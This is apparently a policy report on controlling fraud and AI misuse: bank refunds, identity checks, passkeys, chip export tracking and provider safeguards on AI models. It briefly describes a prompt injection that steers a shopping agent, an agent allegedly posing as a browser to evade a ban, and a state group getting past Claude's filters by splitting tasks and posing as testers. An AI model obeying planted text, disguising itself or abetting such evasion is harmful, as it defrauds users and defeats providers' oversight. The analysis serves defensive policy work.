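Figures from UK Finance, which represents the banks, are less encouraging. Push-payment losses rose 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). UK Finance counts scams by the date the bank closed the claim, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the scams in the 2025 figure happened before the duty began. Frontier counted scams by payment date and could not yet assess investment scams.

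Frontier compares the £73 million saving with £44 to £56 million a year in extra costs for the firms. However, losses on international scam payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that rise were fraud displaced from domestic payments, the net saving would be £34 million, less than the cost. Some of the rise would surely have happened anyway, and Frontier argues that AI and the growth of online payments would have pushed domestic scams up without the duty to refund. The refunds clearly help victims, and the case that they also reduce fraud is good but not settled.

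Refunds did not make customers noticeably careless. Firms rejected about 3 percent of claims for carelessness, though some said the rule was hard to apply even when they suspected it. The PSR (2026) reports that victims had recovered 88 percent of the money lost in eligible scams by March 2026, but only 301,500 of 438,300 claims were eligible. The regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

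UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds help victims but don't stop fraud, and that social media companies should face tougher duties because so much fraud starts on their platforms. Banks, which UK Finance represents, would gain from sharing the cost of refunds. But they see a scam only at the payment stage, and an advertisement for a fake investment reaches thousands of people before any of them pays.

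### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea's identity-check law targeted abusive comments, not payment fraud. From July 2007, large websites had to verify users' names and national resident registration numbers before letting them post comments. The law followed several celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments. It applied first to sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors and later to those with more than 100,000.

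The checks made it easier to find and punish people who wrote abusive comments, but did not prevent anyone from writing them. Poynter (2012) cites a study by the Korean communications regulator that put the drop in malicious comments at 0.9 percent. Korean press reports described this as a fall in the malicious share of all comments, from 13.9 to 13 percent, which would mean that about one malicious comment in 15 disappeared. The effect was small either way, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of it the law caused.

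Abusive users could move to sites the law did not cover. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* says they posted on foreign news sites. In 2009 Google disabled uploads and comments for YouTube users whose country setting was South Korea rather than verify them, but Koreans could get around this by choosing another country. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) still judged the policy a partial success, partly because it kept public support.

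The law also led websites to collect data they would not otherwise have needed. In July 2011 attackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular sites, Nate and Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) reports that the government decided within weeks to drop the system.

On August 23, 2012, the eight judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law requiring real names online, finding that fear of punishment discouraged people from voicing dissent (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). In 2021 the court also struck down a separate rule that required real-name checks on news sites during election campaigns (Election Judgments, 2021, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*).

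### What fraudsters buy, rent and steal

Stolen names and identity numbers are useful to criminals only where a website accepts them as proof. Criminals can buy other kinds of proof at a market price.

Criminals who need a phone number can rent one to receive a single text message. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a University of Cambridge project, found that in the year to July 2025 sellers charged an average of $0.10 to verify a fake account with a British number, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. In 2024 the news site 404 Media bought pictures of fake identity documents for $15 each from a service called OnlyFake, and used one to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. Australian police have warned foreign students not to sell their bank accounts, for which criminals pay a few hundred dollars or a commission. In 2023 the Chinese outlet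 BlockBeats reported that buyers were paying $30 or less for accounts with World, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different person.

| What the website asks for | What the fraudster gets | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| A code sent by text | A rented number | $0.10 to $4.93 |
| A photo of an identity document | A generated image | $15 |
| A verified bank account | A real person's account | A few hundred dollars |
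| Proof of being a unique person | An account someone else enrolled | $30 or less |

These prices come from different years and countries, so they give only an order of magnitude. A text-message code adds almost nothing to the cost of a scam that brings in thousands of dollars, but it can wipe out the profit of a spammer who earns a few cents per account.

In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies under the stolen identities of Americans. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to log in from the United States. Because the identities belonged to real people and the laptops were the employers' own, both could pass the companies' checks.

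### Fake faces and fake documents

Many banks open accounts remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a short video of their face. Software compares the two faces and runs a *liveness check*, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera.

A fraudster can hold a photograph, a mask or a screen up to the camera. Liveness checks catch many of these attempts by looking for glare, flat surfaces or missing depth. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a generated video directly into the app. Such a video has no glare or screen edge to detect, so the app has to verify that the images came from a real camera on an unmodified phone.

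Police cases show that the method works. Hong Kong police said that criminals had used eight stolen identity cards in 2023 to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts, and had fooled facial recognition with AI-made faces at least 20 times. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often altered or generated identity documents.

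It is much less clear how common these attacks are. Most of the statistics come from companies that sell detection software, and banks can count only the fakes they notice. Image generators have also improved greatly since those cases, so older detection rates are weak evidence about current fakes.

Reading a passport's chip is a better check than inspecting a picture of the passport. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and photograph, which the issuing government has signed digitally. A phone can read the chip and check the signature. An image generator can draw a convincing passport but cannot produce the signature, just as a skimmer cannot produce the code from a bank card's chip. The bank still has to confirm that the person holding the passport is its owner, and people without such a passport need another way to prove their identity.

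### Passkeys

The best defense against fake faces at login is to use *passkeys* instead of asking for a face over the internet. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked keys. The customer's device keeps the private key, and the website stores the public one. At login the website sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address of the site the browser is visiting. A look-alike site cannot use that signature to log in at the real bank, because the signature covers the wrong address. The customer also has no code that a fraudster could persuade them to read out over the phone.

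Google and researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego, tested the idea on Google's users and published the results in 2019. Their table of prevented account takeovers has an entry for physical security keys, which use the same method.

| Check at login | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text | 100% | 96% | 76% |
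| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who use security keys are probably more careful than others, so the last row may slightly overstate how well the keys work. The text-message result also dates from when criminals had to hold each conversation themselves, whereas AI can now run many at once.

Most passkeys sync between a person's devices through an Apple, Google or other cloud account, and are only as safe as that account. A hardware-bound passkey never leaves one chip, so an attacker needs the device itself or control of it. But a customer who loses the device also loses the key. If a bank then lets the customer enroll a new phone with a selfie, attackers will target the selfie check instead of the passkey. Passkeys also don't protect a customer who has been persuaded to send money, since that customer holds the right device.

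### Proving that someone is a person

A business that does not need its customers' names may still want to know that a thousand new accounts belong to a thousand different people. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to show this without revealing who anyone is. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The person can use it at many websites, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link those uses.

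In one design, the person's phone holds a secret number that the issuer has approved without seeing. When the person visits a shop, the phone combines the secret with the shop's name to produce a pseudonym. The shop gets the same pseudonym on every visit, so it can limit each person to one account and keep a banned user out, while other sites get unrelated pseudonyms. The phone uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing why, to show the shop that the pseudonym was made from an approved secret.

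Adler and colleagues do not claim that the credential shows who typed a message. Its holder can lend it to an AI system or sell it. The scheme makes it more expensive to run many fake accounts. At the prices above, 10,000 fake accounts with rented American numbers cost about $2,600, while 10,000 credentials at $30 would cost $300,000. A ban is also harder to evade, because a banned user cannot simply ask the same issuer for a second credential. The protection is strongest against spam and fake reviews, which need many accounts, and weakest against a scammer who needs only one convincing profile and a few hours.

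The largest working system, World, began before the paper. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, co-founded it. Its Orb device scans a person's irises and checks that they have not enrolled before. More than ten million people had enrolled by 2025. Authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop scanning there in 2024.

Governments have started from legal identity instead. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets around the end of 2026 that will let people prove one fact, such as being over 18, without showing a whole document. In 2025 Google began adding zero-knowledge proofs of age to its wallet. These systems use some of the same mathematics, but a proof of age does not stop one person from opening a hundred accounts.

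### Identifying AI agents

When a customer sends an AI agent to buy shoes, the shop needs to know who operates the agent and whether the customer authorized the purchase, so proof of personhood is the wrong test. Until recently, programs identified themselves mainly through a line of text that their operators could set to anything, much like the From line of an email.

Web Bot Auth, a technical proposal from the internet company Cloudflare and others, works like DKIM, the signature check for email, except that the agent signs its requests to websites. In October 2025 Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on this method so that shops can tell approved shopping agents from other bots.

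Payment companies also want evidence of the customer's consent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent and to limits that the customer sets. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, the customer signs a record of what the agent may buy. This is similar to Europe's requirement that a code match the amount and the payee, and the signed record would help settle a dispute over who authorized a purchase.

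A signature identifies an agent's operator, but the agent can still be fooled. A web page can contain hidden text that instructs an agent to buy from a criminal's shop, and a signed agent that obeys is like a customer who approves a scam payment. Spending limits and lists of approved payees reduce the damage. Liability is likely to matter as much as it did for chip terminals, because shops, card issuers and AI companies can each argue that one of the others should have stopped the payment.

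Signing is also voluntary. An agent that works through its owner's browser can look like the owner. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its shopping agent had posed as an ordinary Chrome browser to get around Amazon's ban. To make signing compulsory, a website would have to turn away every unsigned visitor, including human shoppers.

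## Can control of chips and cloud computing limit AI misuse?

Large AI models train and run on specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a few companies make nearly all of the good ones. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it began to restrict renting them over the internet too. These controls can slow a government or large company that wants to build a strong model, but they barely affect a fraudster who needs a few thousand emails. They also become less effective as training models of the same ability takes less computing each year.

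### A few makers and a bulky product

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the AI chips sold outside the United States, but factories abroad make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The banking behind spam-advertised shops was about as concentrated in 2010, but those shops could switch banks within weeks, whereas a country that loses access to TSMC needs years to build competitive factories.

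Chips are also easier to track than domain names or copied programs. Sellers can count them, customs officers can inspect shipments, and running ten thousand of them takes a large building and a great deal of electricity.

How much these controls help depends on how much computing the misuse takes. In 2025 testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's figure of 2,788,000 GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, or about 2,000 chips working for two months. Running a model for millions of users also takes many chips, but a single harmful request uses a few chips for seconds.

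Even bulk fraud can require little computing power. A gang could rent one server whose eight GPUs together produce 10,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). That server could write a million personalized emails of 400 tokens each in about 11 hours. MegaSyn, the program that listed toxins, needed only an old MacBook.

Chip controls mostly affect states and large companies. A state isn't seeking a profit that enforcement could remove, so controls have to limit how many chips it can get. The smugglers who supply the state do seek a profit, and enforcement can try to remove it.

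### How well have the export controls held?

An export control is a gatekeeper duty. A company that wants to ship an advanced chip to China needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The duty is easiest to enforce against the first seller, but chip designers often don't sell directly to users. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can divert it.

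The researcher Erich Grunewald described the usual method of smuggling chips into China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

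*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner equates this to the computing power of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can count undetected shipments. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest.

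*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found evidence that nearly 300,000 units of AI computing power had been smuggled by the end of 2025. One unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip, so these figures are not directly comparable with a count of chips. The paper's median estimate of the true total is 660,000 units, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Investigators could therefore have found nearly all of the smuggled computing power or only about a fifth of it.

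A third is a large leak, but it doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have bought far more chips in an open market. The US government has also loosened the controls itself. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits, in April 2025 and reversed the ban a few months later. That December it said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

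Sellers had little reason to scrutinize their customers. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or is sent on to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that AI chip companies typically have less experience with sensitive exports than defense companies do. It recommended stricter checks on distributors and a requirement to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands.

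In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to Transformer. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Both of these claims can be true, since most of the smuggling happens after a legal sale.

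### How a signal can show where a chip is

BIS looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to customers abroad. A location check would add evidence from the chip itself. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is a poor choice because the signals often can't get through data center walls and an owner can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several methods and judged timing a signal the most promising.

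The method uses trusted computers at known locations, called landmark servers. A landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, as a device with a passkey does at login. The signature shows which chip answered, and the landmark records how long the answer took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

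Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fiber, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The lower limit holds only if the owner has no faster route, such as a radio link, so a cautious regulator would use 1,500 km. The chip is probably much closer than either limit, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

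If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out Shenzhen, which is under 900 km from Hanoi. The system therefore needs landmarks close to the data centers it checks. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. Neither figure includes the cost of investigators to follow up the alarms.

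A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Copying the chip's secret key would work better, because another machine could then answer from the permitted place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip could potentially do this. They propose identifying each GPU by small peculiarities of its hardware instead of a key. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

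### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment of chip-tracking methods so far is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It considered five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections of chips mailed in by their owners, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and signal timing. It judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

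Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. CSET then compared inspections and signal timing in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. Because this result held in every scenario, it probably does not depend on one doubtful cost figure, but a simulation cannot show how smugglers would actually respond.

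CSET recommends signal timing, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. It wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times, and a certified third party to run the servers, because chip sellers would have a conflict of interest.

CSET also warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes two of them. Signal timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. It also cannot show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a company in China uses it over the internet.

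A location check also doesn't stop a smuggled chip from working, and American officials cannot seize a chip that is already in a Chinese data center. The check can show which reseller lost the chip, so that BIS can stop that reseller from buying more. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is unknowable.

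### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Members of Congress from both parties introduced it in May 2025. In July 2026 it and two other chip bills became part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), an article on Sen. Jim Banks's website.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach all three to the final defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Measures under negotiation can still be dropped. In December 2025 lawmakers left out one that would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores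 Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a lobbying win for Nvidia.

The Chip Security Act does not prescribe signal timing. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that a smuggler can prepare for a scheduled inspection. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Companies would also have to report when a check fails to confirm a chip's expected location, including when the chip never answers.

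As quoted, the requirement would apply only to chips exported after it takes effect, not to those already abroad. Britain's steering-lock rule had the same gap. The gap should close faster for chips, because AI companies replace them every few years.

The chip industry has mainly objected that the tracking technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar argument on the grounds that chips sit inside servers in complicated data centers.

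That objection is now hard to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the 450,000 estimate. Nvidia gave no start date, and according to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's two newest chip families support.

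Nvidia has also argued that customers will distrust chips with hidden controls, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its products. Foreign buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips are worse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that, by its own terms, the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip. This answers much of the objection, but without such a mechanism smuggled chips would keep running. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect. That would turn a tracking system into a control that blocks use, giving foreign customers more reason to worry.

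### Renting a chip instead of smuggling one

A company that cannot buy a chip can rent one in someone else's data center. For most of the period since 2022, this was legal even for Chinese companies. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to get around the chip controls.

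Cloud computing should be easier to control than chips, since the provider keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer at any time. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require know-your-customer checks, modeled on those in banking, for customers who rent enough computing to train the most advanced models. The provider would not have to read its customers' data, because it can learn a lot from the number of chips and the length of the rental.

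In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, using details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and to report those who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a provisional threshold for such models of 10^26 total calculations in training. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

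A different restriction, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already providing that much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The rule also requires licenses to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception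 for many American companies.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure for rating chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s across one data center or a group of linked ones. At $2 an hour per chip, the price in Allen's testimony, renting that many for a year costs about $13 million. Few customers spend that much, so a provider can afford to investigate each of them, and the penalty gives it a reason to, much as Visa's fines gave banks a reason to investigate illegal shops.

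A provider still has to find out who owns its customer. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in another country and hide the connection, as chip smugglers do with shell companies. It could also stay below the limit by spreading its work over several unconnected data centers. Splitting the training of a single model this way would slow it considerably, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running many copies of a finished model in different places is easy, so the rule is better suited to limiting training than large-scale use.

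The rule does not restrict most criminals. A scam gang outside the embargoed countries can rent as much computing power as it can pay for, and a gang inside them can still rent fewer than 760 chips. The 2024 proposal would at least have given investigators a name to start from, although the name could be false, since fake identity documents are cheap.

The Institute for Security and Technology reported in February 2026 that Congress was also debating a Remote Access Security Act. According to Faisal, the chip bills headed for the defense bill include language on remote access by Chinese AI companies. A law would give the November rule firmer legal footing, which Nvidia says it supports.

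Nvidia has begun its own checks, asking cloud companies for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips to the companies, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Demand exceeds supply, so cloud companies can hardly refuse.

Richard Rudometkin, who sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He still supported the rules if they would help get chips to the right people.

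### What happens when training needs less computing?

All of these limits assume that building a dangerous model takes a great deal of computing, which becomes less true every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability each year with about one-sixth as much computing as the year before.

The table starts with a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today and applies that rate for three years. The last column shows how long training would take on 760 H100s, the most a data center can provide to Chinese companies without a license, if the chips average 40 percent of their top speed.

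| Years from now | Operations needed | Training time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 18 days |

A limit that blocks the training of such a model today would do almost nothing to stop it in three years. It already allows a lot of training. For example, DeepSeek's final V3 training run would have taken about five months on 760 chips.

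Frontier models have also needed less computing than people thought. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A reporting rule with the threshold from Biden's 2023 order would have missed those models, some of which advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders would have trouble enforcing such a threshold even if it were set at the right level.

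Governments can lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but each reduction subjects more ordinary customers, such as universities and small companies, to checks and makes each check less likely to find misuse. If the threshold had to fall to one-sixth of its level each year to limit the same capability, it would drop from 760 chips to about four within three years.

Computing power still matters for developing the most advanced models. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments that came before. A company short of chips can run fewer of those experiments. A company can avoid some of these costs by training on a stronger model's answers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids training costs entirely.

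For a country that has to train its own models, the sixfold figure gives a rough estimate of the delay a control causes. If smuggling and domestic production leave the country with a tenth of the computing it would otherwise have, it reaches a given level of ability about 15 months later. With a hundredth, the delay is about two and a half years. This assumes that its researchers get the same improvements in algorithms as everyone else and that its supply of chips stays the same.

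The value of a 15-month delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies could use it to find and fix many of the flaws that a stronger model would exploit. The delay helps much less against a new toxin, for which there may be no defense to prepare.

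## Does keeping a model behind an API stop misuse?

Chip limits don't affect a criminal who needs only a few answers from a model. But a company that keeps the model on its own computers receives every request and can refuse it. In 2026, AI companies used this control to decide who could get help with hacking from their strongest models. They had much more trouble with organized groups that opened thousands of accounts, and closing those accounts seems to have achieved less than changing what the model revealed.

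### Rules that the server enforces

A usage policy is a conduct rule, and a customer who breaks it faces no consequences until the provider notices. The provider can back the policy with infrastructure controls. It can check customers' identities before giving them access, and cap the number of requests per account. It can run requests and answers through a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, and block what is forbidden. It can keep logs that help its staff work out what an account was doing and which other accounts resemble it. It can also close accounts or withdraw the model, and customers who never had a copy cannot keep using it.

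Anthropic turned one of its rules into a control by changing its API. Its model, Claude, may reason in writing before it answers, and the API keeps a record of this reasoning, called a thinking block. Developers used to be able to edit the rest of the conversation around that record. Anthropic says such edits have legitimate uses but are also a common way to collect training data for a rival model, which its usage policy already prohibited. New API accounts can no longer make these edits on several recent models, and no account can make them on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. The policy worked only if Anthropic caught the offender. Where the new restriction applies, the API refuses the edit whatever its purpose, so honest developers also have to find another way to do the same thing.

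### What the logs catch

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The customers behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. One operation was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users, and others involved systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic used the cases to improve its safeguards and passed intelligence to the authorities where it thought that appropriate. A model provider may have a written record of much of what a customer is planning, whereas a bank or chip seller learns little about its customers' plans.

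The report can't show how well the filters work, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and could not count misuse it missed. A banned customer can also go to another provider or download a model.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. The group got harmful work through by splitting it into pieces that looked harmless and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defenses. A filter that processes one request at a time cannot verify such a claim. Anthropic noticed the pattern in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts.

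Anderljung and Hazell pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot's developer often can't tell whether a question comes from a burglar or a security guard. In 2026 the two largest American AI companies began asking customers to prove that they were legitimate users.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard filters. Security workers who passed OpenAI's vetting got looser filters for defensive tasks, such as finding flaws in code, studying malware and checking that a fix works. A small number of organizations got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorized attacks, the kind companies commission to test their own defenses.

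OpenAI illustrated the levels with a flaw that the developers of a popular web framework had disclosed in December 2025. When asked for a working attack, the standard model refused and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and tried it on a dummy server. It still refused to aim the attack at a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared that attack.

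OpenAI's filters still block users with trusted access from stealing passwords, hiding inside a victim's network, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Since June 1, 2026, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on phishing-resistant account security. Organizations can instead vouch for their own login systems. OpenAI added hardware passkeys to the program in September.

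OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The public model therefore had roughly the same hacking skill, and anyone who got past its filters could use that skill without special access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model, and at first gave it only to organizations that secure critical software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Later that year Anthropic said a wide release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other AI developer had yet built. A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions.

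In June Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class of models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the Fable, Opus and Sonnet models the company now sells to the public have filters that block most security work. In that announcement, on October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older program into one with three tiers. The table draws on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

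| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack programs and other offensive tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques | Organizations vetted together with the US government | 25 | None set |

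All three tiers include Mythos, and in all of them Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (such as those that booters sell), physical damage, extortion and election interference, along with any request with a stated malicious intent. The last prohibition catches only people who admit what they are doing, so the program depends on knowing who its users are.

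An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Criminals in Hong Kong have fooled this kind of remote check with AI-made faces. Applicants for the Red Team tier must provide evidence that is harder to fake. A small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognized certificates and supply a recent client document. Larger firms can point to an accreditation or to a published flaw credited to them by name, and Anthropic wants links that it can check at the source. An impostor can replace a lost ordinary account in minutes, but replacing a fake testing firm could take a year.

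Anthropic largely has to trust an organization's promise that it runs background checks on its staff, but the server enforces some of the program's other security requirements. For example, if a customer on Anthropic's own platform puts more people in the Red Team tier than the limit allows, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it separately approves each service that a member wants to sell to its own customers. Anthropic says it may refuse an applicant because of the laws where the applicant operates, or because the applicant mostly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

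The legitimate use was large enough to explain why Anthropic did not refuse everyone. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that more than 33,000 of the flaws found this way had been rated critical or high. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But the flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and the same findings would be very valuable to a criminal.

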